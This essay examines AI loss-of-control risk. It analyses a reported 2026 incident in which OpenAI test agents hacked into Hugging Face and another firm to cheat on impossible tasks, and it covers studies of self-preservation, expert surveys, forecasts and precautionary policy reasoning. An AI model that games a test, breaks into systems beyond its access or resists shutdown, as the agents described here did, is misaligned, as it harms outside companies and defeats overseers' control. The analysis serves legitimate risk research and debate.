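In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN expert body that Bengio co-chairs, described the Hugging Face incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one route to loss of control (*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*). In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

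The Panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It says it is not predicting disaster, but that halting this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. It concedes a good deal to the sceptics by calling the neglect of basic cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson". It is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

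All three conditions held, but in a mild form. The unwanted goal was to cheat on a test. The agents were capable enough to break into two companies, but there is no sign that they could have resisted people trying to stop them. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some noted the error and waited. For more than a week nobody was directing or constraining the agents, mainly because nobody at OpenAI had noticed what they were doing. In a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators nevertheless called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. That judgment depends on how fast capabilities grow, which the incident can't show.

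Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the Panel's framing of the incident as misalignment. They argue that, technically, the system did not fail, and that harmful shortcuts became the logical route because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left its norms weak or unenforced. In their view, calling this misalignment shifts blame from the people who built and ran the system to the system itself, and helps companies advertise how powerful their models are. They want to rely more on ordinary corporate liability, because it does not depend on disputed claims about catastrophe.

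Tucker and colleagues also criticise the Panel for reading human motives into text. The brief has a disclaimer that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it then describes agents as having "willingly" taken risks to benefit the group. The critics hold that an agent's written reasoning reflects only what is plausible given its training data and the context.

This caution is sensible when applied to motives, because METR's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face relies heavily on what the agents wrote. But the break-in itself isn't a matter of interpretation, and agents changed what they were doing after reading the messages.

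Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow News in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was "a PR announcement first". But Hugging Face had reported the intrusion several days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, so OpenAI can't have invented the event. Hutchins also saw a difficulty with the liability approach, since the law punishes people who hack knowingly and OpenAI may not have intended to attack anyone.

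Much of the dispute is about what "misalignment" means. Tucker and colleagues write that "This is not a case of misalignment", but a system that does something its developers never wanted because it follows the incentives they created is a standard example of misalignment. Their explanation, which includes impossible tasks and unenforced norms, is close to OpenAI's and the Panel's. The agents tried to get out because they were misaligned and succeeded because security was poor, and a company can be negligent about both alignment and security.

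They disagree about what the incident implies. If the main fault was carelessness, courts and regulators can deal with it using existing tools, and the incident offers little guidance about more capable systems. If the main fault lies in how developers train agents, even a careful company could have the same trouble once its agents are better at finding weaknesses than its staff are at fixing them.

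### What evidence would separate the two readings

OpenAI's later tests support the view that the failure was avoidable. OpenAI repeated the cyber tasks with the instructions and software it uses for its commercial ChatGPT models, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also says that the monitoring system it already had would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if the system had been running. METR did not check either finding.

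Even a hundredfold drop may leave a problem at this scale. If 1,200 agents in a batch would otherwise misbehave, about 12 still would, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

Comparing models in the same environment is another way to test the readings. In the scenarios of Zhang and colleagues, the rate of self-preservation ranged from 4% to 64% across models, so the environment alone can't explain the behaviour, and training evidently makes a large difference. This counts against an explanation based only on weak security, but it doesn't absolve the companies, which also choose how to train their models. The range is also mildly encouraging because it suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour, unless the models with low scores are just better at recognising a test.

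Researchers could also rerun the Hugging Face conditions with one change at a time, such as replacing the impossible tasks with solvable ones or giving agents credit for reporting that a task can't be done. If the break-outs stopped, the cause would be a badly designed test, which is easy to fix. If agents kept attacking outside systems when they had an honest way to succeed, there would be much stronger support for the Panel's concern about training. Agents were already told to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail, so a clearer prohibition alone seems unlikely to be enough.

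A longer record of incidents should help test both views. If Tucker and colleagues are right, break-outs will become rare once companies apply ordinary security and face real penalties. The Panel's concern would gain support if agents began defeating defences that competent outsiders had judged sound. To tell which is happening, researchers need to know how many runs went well, how good the defences were, and how the behaviour developed in training.

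Companies hold nearly all of this information. In July, METR proposed that they log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious to independent investigation, including of the "motives" behind an agent's actions, as The Decoder reports. METR later carried out its own investigation at OpenAI, but the agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training.

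## How far expert opinion is evidence of the risk

Few people outside the AI companies can rerun the experiments or read the agents' logs, so ministers and voters mostly have to decide whom to believe. The people who know the technology best disagree. Bengio and Hinton say AI could end in catastrophe, while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is confident that it won't.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone who can't judge a subject can still have good reason to trust one expert over another. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

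### Arguments and agreement

A novice can check some of what an expert says, such as the arithmetic that shows when an agent does better by cheating than by working honestly. But only specialists can investigate whether real training produces agents with stable goals, and they still disagree about it. For questions like that, Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a polished debater can give the same impression.

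Neither side clearly wins on this test. Bengio and Russell have a good answer to the claim that a machine without instincts would have no reason to resist shutdown, but only a partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a capable system isn't automatically a powerful one. LeCun also has replies, but some depend on a kind of AI that companies don't yet sell.

Counting the experts who agree can mislead if they didn't reach their views independently. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds on whether the risk is serious, and thinks an expert is twice as likely to issue a warning if the risk is serious than if it isn't. One warning raises the probability from 50% to 67%. A second warning, from an equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently, raises it to 80%. But if the second expert would have repeated whatever the first said, the probability stays at 67%, no matter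 how many more such experts join them. Goldman argues that a second opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right than when that expert is wrong.

Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger group of experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. One reason to doubt the principle is that people choose whom to follow. If careful people tend to pick sound leaders, a large following is some evidence that the leader is sound.

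Many of the thousands of people who signed the open letters had read the same few arguments, so their signatures are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate investigations. Bengio's opinion is stronger evidence than a follower's, because he resisted those arguments for years before ChatGPT changed his mind. But ChatGPT influenced many of his colleagues too, and if they misread what it meant, they may all have made the same mistake. Sceptics also influence one another, and a researcher who finds talk of extinction silly because everyone else in the laboratory does adds no evidence to LeCun's opinion.

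Language models' answers are an extreme case of opinions that are not independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a standard survey question. The models learned from human writing, which includes this debate, so their answers do not count as 241 extra opinions, and arguably do not add even one.

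### What the credentials certify

A Turing Award for outstanding work in computing doesn't show that the winner can predict how companies, armies and legislatures will use the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, likewise cautions that its respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors.

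Bengio's credentials support some premises of his argument more than others. He is well placed to say whether developers know how to give an AI system exactly the goals they want. An economist or a security engineer may know more than he does about whether businesses will give such a system the money and access it needs, because that depends on how organisations behave. His credentials are even weaker evidence on whether a treaty would work.

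Credentials also can't settle a dispute between people with the same credentials. *P(doom)* is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists published guesses of 0% from LeCun, about 50% from Hinton and Christiano, and almost 100% from the long-standing pessimists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy.

Listing experts' guesses together makes them look more comparable than they are. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Others estimate the chance of something short of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial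 Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, and Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". By 2025 Bengio was telling other researchers that nobody knows the probability.

### Who gains from a warning

Interests can distort findings without anyone lying. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. (Companies may also choose more promising drugs to test, so the whole gap need not be bias.)

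Critics of AI companies suspect that frightening claims work as advertising, because people will assume that a product that could end the world is very powerful. Large companies might also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

These suspicions fit some warnings better than others. Saying that a model is too good at hacking to release makes the model look impressive. But it is unflattering for a company to admit that its agents broke into another firm and that it took more than a week to notice, especially if it hopes to sell agents to banks. It also matters whether the person or company giving a warning gives something up by doing so. Anthropic gained publicity by holding back Mythos but lost sales, whereas the heads of the labs gave up nothing by signing a one-sentence statement about extinction.

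The theory that the warnings are advertising doesn't explain why Hinton left Google, or why academics with no product to sell are worried. But people who give warnings can have other interests. LawZero attracts donations and public money because people take the danger seriously, and Goldman notes that a research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win funds. LeCun's company gains if investors decide that language models are a dead end. A novice therefore has reason to discount both camps somewhat, but this gives little help in choosing between them.

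### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because some claims that only a specialist can judge now can eventually be checked by anyone. Today it takes an astronomer to say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but people there on that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right.

Both camps have made bad predictions about AI. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals kept hiring them. In January 2022 LeCun said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were getting this right within about a year.

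Such examples are easy to pick selectively. The Forecasting Research Institute has tracked forecasters' accuracy more systematically. In 2022 it gathered 169 people for a forecasting tournament, some of them specialists and the rest "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records across many subjects. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

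Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

The specialists' forecasts were closer on AI, but specialists expected too much of other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50, and the specialists on that subject $3.50. People who work on a technology may simply tend to expect a lot from it, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better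 than a simple formula that extended existing trends.

The tournament was also meant to show whether good short-term forecasters hold different views about extinction from less accurate ones. The correlation between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk was close to zero, so the scores so far barely help in deciding whether to trust the worried forecasters or the unworried ones.

AI researchers have also brought their own forecasts forward. In a 2022 survey, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question a year later, the date had moved to 2047. Underestimating AI's speed counts against any reassurance that depends on having decades to prepare, though it doesn't mean researchers have underestimated the danger.

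### What the surveys asked

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They randomly assigned some respondents one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

When the question named "future AI advances" as the cause, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. When it named people's inability to control future advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. For a version limited to the next 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

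The second result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, and it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but random assignment makes the groups comparable. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

Wording had much larger effects on dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question said *occupation* instead of *task*, the date moved 69 years later, to 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave far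 lower estimates.

Even professional forecasters can misinterpret survey results because of how a question was worded. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of one result after a critic objected that the question had asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge events. Expecting a quarter of the panel to say that AI progress was rapid is not the same as seeing a 25% chance of rapid progress.

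The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" also describe the respondents poorly. About 68% of those surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

### Who answers

Advocates often cite the finding that 38% of these researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But 85% of the people contacted did not reply. The response rate alone therefore leaves a wide range for the true share, from about 6% if all of the people who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, to about 91% if they all would have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, and Grace and colleagues took sensible precautions. They described the subject vaguely in the invitations, paid people $50, and looked for signs of response bias without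 finding a large one.

Other surveys show how the people who answer may differ from those who don't. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which those who replied had less influential publication records than those who didn't, and were more likely to work in universities. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) reproduce the letter they had sent more than a decade earlier to the 100 most-cited people in the field. They urged people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided. But they also said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, and its subtitle, which included the word "Dangers", is unlikely to have encouraged sceptics to reply.

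Survey results can shift greatly when respondents select themselves out of interest in the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a version of Grace and colleagues' first question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers, though the wording differed slightly and AI had progressed for two years between the surveys. Selection can also lower estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since they are more likely to enter it.

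### Why specialists disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers. About 10% of those he emailed responded. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, thinks people can always switch it off, and considers catastrophic risks overstated. The other sees future AI as an agent that may develop drives of its own.

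Field found that experts agree more than their public debate suggests. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These views are compatible, and at least a fifth of respondents must have held both.

Field also found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence". Russell's coffee robot illustrates this idea, and the argument for loss of control depends on it. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, and he suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

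This explanation would favor those who warn of catastrophe, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a safety fellowship. He directly tested the effect of reading by randomly giving participants one of four short texts, but their opinions changed too little to establish any effect.

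Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a longer attempt at persuasion, among 22 people who disagreed, that ended much the same way. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A very large gap remained after members of both groups had spent dozens of hours on the question. They could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case can't explain the gap. They probably started from different views of how the world works, such as how often a new technology overturns everything and how quickly institutions react.

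### Specialists and general forecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results from May and June, including estimates of the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical work. Much of the disagreement about the danger may therefore come from different expectations of how fast AI will progress.

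In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. But 42% of the specialists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. This shared background is a reason to give the specialists' agreement less weight, even if they are right.

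For smaller disasters, the order is reversed. In 2026 the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently think serious harm from AI is likely but doubt that it would reach a vast scale.

The same panel also expects great benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the forecasts for rapid progress.

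Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report higher estimates from a different kind of expert. They questioned 272 people in 37 countries who work on AI risk and governance, in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, participants saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Participants gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody takes additional measures. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5%, or 12% if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

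A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts rated only subjects they knew, where their concern may be greatest. They also acknowledge that some experts nominated themselves and that none was chosen for a record of accurate predictions. The results are reported as means, which a few very worried people can raise.

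| Study | Harm | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (median expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median expert) |
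| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Differences in definition explain much of the spread in estimates, but not all of it. The institute's experts put the chance of the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 62% by 2050. If it does happen by then, they thought there was a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. That is lower than the 21.5% from Saeri and colleagues' experts, although the institute's threshold for deaths is far easier to meet.

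### From many estimates to one

Suppose three experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 20%. Their average is 8.4% and their median is 5%. A third method converts each probability into odds, multiplies the three together, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability. This geometric mean of odds comes to about 2.3%. All three methods are respectable, and the largest result is more than three times the smallest.

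An extreme answer affects the average, the median and the geometric mean of the odds differently. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.1%, 5% and 20%. If the lowest answer falls to 0.01%, the average and the median hardly change, but the geometric mean drops from about 2.3% to 1.1%. If the highest answer rises to 90% instead, the average rises from about 8% to 32% and the geometric mean to about 7%, while the median stays at 5%. An answer of exactly 0%, which LeCun reportedly gives, brings the geometric mean to zero whatever the other two experts think.

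The average makes sense for someone who thinks one of the three is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean gives very small probabilities a lot of weight, which is a good idea only if the sceptic can tell one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. In the institute's tournament, the median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but only on short-term questions with answers people could check. Two headlines that give "the expert view" as 5% and 16% may be reporting the same survey, since those are the median and mean answers to Grace and colleagues' first question.

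### The two official assessments

Governments have also asked scientists to assess the evidence together. More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and advisers nominated by governments commented on it. The report concluded that general-purpose AI was improving quickly, especially in mathematics, software and autonomous work, and that tests before release did not reliably predict how systems behaved in use. It judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, and it recorded wide disagreement about how likely loss of control was. The report came out in February, before the summer's incidents.

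The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed in July. The UN General Assembly created the Panel, which has 40 members from 37 countries. They include doctors, economists, physicists, a philosopher and the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio. The members took up their posts in February and wrote the report in about six weeks. It covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety, and its central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to UN News' *'The science is here'*, the Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, growing evidence that some don't, and no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

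The lack of a guarantee does not imply a high probability of disaster, and the Panel's co-chairs stressed the uncertainty. At the United Nations launch briefing, Bengio said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau. He saw no evidence of one but acknowledged that companies might reach one the following month. Ressa said that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by a factor of ten, and that the Panel could not draw confident conclusions about jobs or the wider economy.

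Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on every finding. That is plausible, since the most alarming claims are hard to get through such a process, but the most reassuring claims are hard to get through too. The findings are the ones every member could accept, so they are little evidence of how worried the typical member is.

The two assessments are also weaker evidence than two independent ones would be, because Bengio chaired the first, co-chairs the second, and has signed most of the public warnings. Dozens of other people had to agree with the text, which limits his influence somewhat, but a government that treats the reports and the open letters as separate confirmations is partly counting his opinion several times.

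At the launch, reporters asked several times why the Panel made no recommendations. One pointed out that the UN's climate scientists had spent years describing a problem without getting governments to solve it. Bengio replied that facts become distorted when people mix them with preferences, and that other UN bodies exist to discuss policy. That is a good reason to separate science from policy, but the scientific work is still hard to inspect. Readers can't tell from a negotiated text who wanted stronger or weaker wording, or which members had examined a finding themselves. A philosopher who approves a paragraph about model testing is probably trusting the computer scientists, who in turn probably trust the doctors on vaccines. Outsiders would need the drafts or a record of dissent to work out how many independent judgments support each conclusion.

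## Whether to act before the evidence is conclusive

A government that waits for experts to agree about AI may wait until it is too late, but one that acts now may get stuck with the wrong remedy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers improve their best systems from month to month, while researchers need much longer to find out how those systems affect society, and major laws usually take years.

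The report gives two main reasons why the evidence is late. Scientists can't reliably predict what a new model will do or explain why it did it, and companies keep much of what they know to themselves, including problems they found in their own tests. A law requiring disclosure could reduce the secrecy fairly quickly, but legislation can't provide the scientific understanding that is missing. The UN's scientific panel described the same dilemma in July 2026, and GDN Online quotes the Secretary-General as saying that "the cost of waiting is rising".

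People who warn of catastrophe argue that regulating AI unnecessarily would be a much smaller mistake than acting too late, because governments can repeal a bad regulation but cannot reverse an extinction. If the worst outcome is severe and permanent, they argue, governments should act on much weaker evidence than they would normally want.

### Three principles that people run together

Three principles could justify that answer, and they don't always give the same advice.

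The expected loss from a bad outcome is how bad it would be multiplied by how likely it is. Protection is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is how a careful person decides whether to buy insurance.

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds only that a lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing. Hardly anyone disagrees with this, but it doesn't specify what to do. The strong form, in the version Applegate describes in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, restricts activities with uncertain but potentially serious consequences until the uncertainty is largely resolved.

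The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing. A product stays on sale in the meantime if a regulator must prove it dangerous, but stays off the market if its maker must prove it safe.

In the slides for a 2024 talk, *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects*, Bengio wrote that uncertainty "means we need the precautionary principle", especially for large-scale misuse and loss of control. In 2026 he made a more specific request to the Security Council, that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe. Strong versions of the precautionary principle often include such a rule, but a country can adopt the rule without the rest of the principle, as countries do for new medicines.

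### The expected-loss calculation

Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *r* the share of that probability a measure would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the measure. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the loss would be 100 times the cost (*L* = 100, *C* = 1) and the measure removes a fifth of the risk. The measure is then worth taking if *p* is above 1 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 5%. The median answer in the largest survey of AI researchers was also 5%, so on these invented figures the typical respondent would be undecided about the measure.

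Most public argument is about *p*, but the answer depends just as much on *r*:

| Share of the risk the measure removes | Probability of catastrophe needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% |

Two people who agree that the risk of AI catastrophe is 5% should still disagree about a licensing law if one thinks it would remove half the risk and the other thinks it would remove a twentieth. Someone who is very frightened of AI can, without contradiction, oppose a measure that would barely help.

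A measure can also raise the risk. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of removing 40% of the risk and a 40% chance of backfiring and raising it by 10%. The net reduction, *r*, is then 0.24 − 0.04, or 0.2, and the break-even probability is still 5%. But if backfiring would raise the risk by 50%, perhaps because careful developers obey the law and a careless one takes the lead, *r* falls to 0.04 and the break-even probability rises to 25%.

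### When the loss has no limit

If the losses from extinction include every future person who would never be born, as some people believe, *L* has no obvious upper limit. If *L* is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any measure that helps at all. The same reasoning also justifies the opposite policy of building advanced AI as fast as possible, if there is a tiny chance that only advanced AI could save humanity from some other extinction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor remark that calculations with infinities tend to end in absurdity. They are right, but the case for acting doesn't need an infinite loss, because the deaths of eight billion people would be loss enough to justify it.

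Narayanan and Kapoor, however, reject the calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Neither basis exists for AI catastrophe, so they regard the published probabilities as personal judgments that policymakers shouldn't plug into a formula.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk may turn out to be zero and that research can help to find out. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such risks with nuclear war, where more observation won't do much to reduce the uncertainty.

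The asteroid is an encouraging example because astronomers had seven years and could watch it from a safe distance. Researchers may not be able to study a dangerous AI system that way. A government that refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to act. If it does nothing, it is behaving as though *p* × *r* × *L* were smaller than *C*. A minister can't use the formula to make the decision when nobody knows the inputs, but can use it to see which assumptions the decision depends on.

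### What delay costs

*C* includes whatever people lose by getting AI's benefits later. Some of those losses are also irreversible, such as the deaths of patients whom an earlier cure would have saved.

About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. On the extreme assumption that advanced AI would prevent nearly all these deaths, each year of delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. If only people alive today count, and the catastrophe would kill all of them, a one-year delay is worthwhile when *p* × *r* is more than 0.75%, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the delay and *r* is the fraction of that risk the delay removes. If the extra year removes a fifth of the risk, *p* has to be above 3.75%. If it removes only a fiftieth, *p* has to be above 37.5%. On the more modest assumption that AI would save a million lives a year, these two thresholds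 for *p* drop to about 0.06% and 0.6%.

Anyone who proposes a pause needs to explain what people would do with the time. A year's pause without safety research might remove almost none of the risk, and sick people would wait longer for treatments that AI could help develop.

### Paying to keep a choice open

Regulators have another choice besides acting now or waiting. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that when they face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. They would spend something now so that they can still act once they know more.

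Using the same invented figures as before (*L* = 100, *C* = 1 and *r* = 0.2), suppose the probability of catastrophe is, as far as anyone can tell, equally likely to be 1% or 20%, and a year of research will reveal which. Acting at once brings an average net gain of 1.1. Waiting, and then acting only if the probability is 20%, brings a gain of 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 1.5 on average. If keeping the measure ready reduces that by 0.1, waiting still brings 1.4, compared with 1.1 for acting at once.

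But this assumes the measure will work just as well next year. If there is more than a 20% chance that it will be too late by then, acting now is better. The argument for waiting also assumes the research will give a clear answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts spent dozens of hours trying to persuade one another and hardly changed their minds.

Much of the dispute over timing is about these two assumptions. LeCun expects gradual progress, so for him waiting carries little risk, while anyone who expects automated research to accelerate it has reason to fear that the chance to act will disappear. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an option in Sunstein's sense.

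### Precaution turned against itself

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of the precautionary principle in its strong form. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he rejected it "because it leads in no directions at all". Every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. He granted that people sensibly buy smoke alarms and insurance against unlikely events. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he allowed that precaution might do some good as "regulatory insurance", but held that this can't justify the principle, because the insurance creates its own dangers.

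This criticism applies well to AI, because a strict precautionary rule would forbid both building frontier models and banning them. A ban might prevent an AI takeover, but it might also delay vaccines, leave defenders without tools against attackers who ignore the ban, and give whoever enforces it a great deal of power.

One reply is that the risks of acting and of waiting are often far from equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of avoiding some offshore oil wells by saving energy, which carries no appreciable danger. This argument works for measures that impose little burden, such as reporting incidents. It works less well for a prohibition on superintelligence, because both supporters and opponents think they are preventing deaths.

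Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for special precautions against them. People sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of an enormous loss. Politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And risk, where the probabilities are known, differs from uncertainty, where they aren't. All three seem to apply to AI, so it would be a mistake to cite Sunstein simply as an opponent of precaution. But he also warns that irreversible harms can be on every side of a question, which applies to AI too.

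In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if a court accepted the whole argument, governments would only have a duty to do something, and they would still have to work out which measures reduce the risk.

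Acting early can lead to poorly targeted rules. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and Clare's report notes that developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which such a threshold doesn't measure. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels all of insurance "high-risk", which covers both software that decides whom to insure and software that merely reads scanned forms. Once companies have organised themselves around such a category, it is hard to change.

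### Who should have to prove what

There are two good arguments for putting the burden of proof on developers. Developers hold most of the evidence, so anyone else who had to prove danger would first have to get it from them. They also make the profit, while other people bear much of the risk.

Bengio concludes in his 2024 slides that no current method can guarantee safety. He describes existing tests as spot checks that could miss a dangerous ability.

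The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and the available test detects the ability 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 2.2%. A regulator who accepts a 5% risk would approve the model, while one who insists on 1% would refuse it on the same evidence. Bengio has called for an international agreement on risk thresholds, which would have to include numbers like these.

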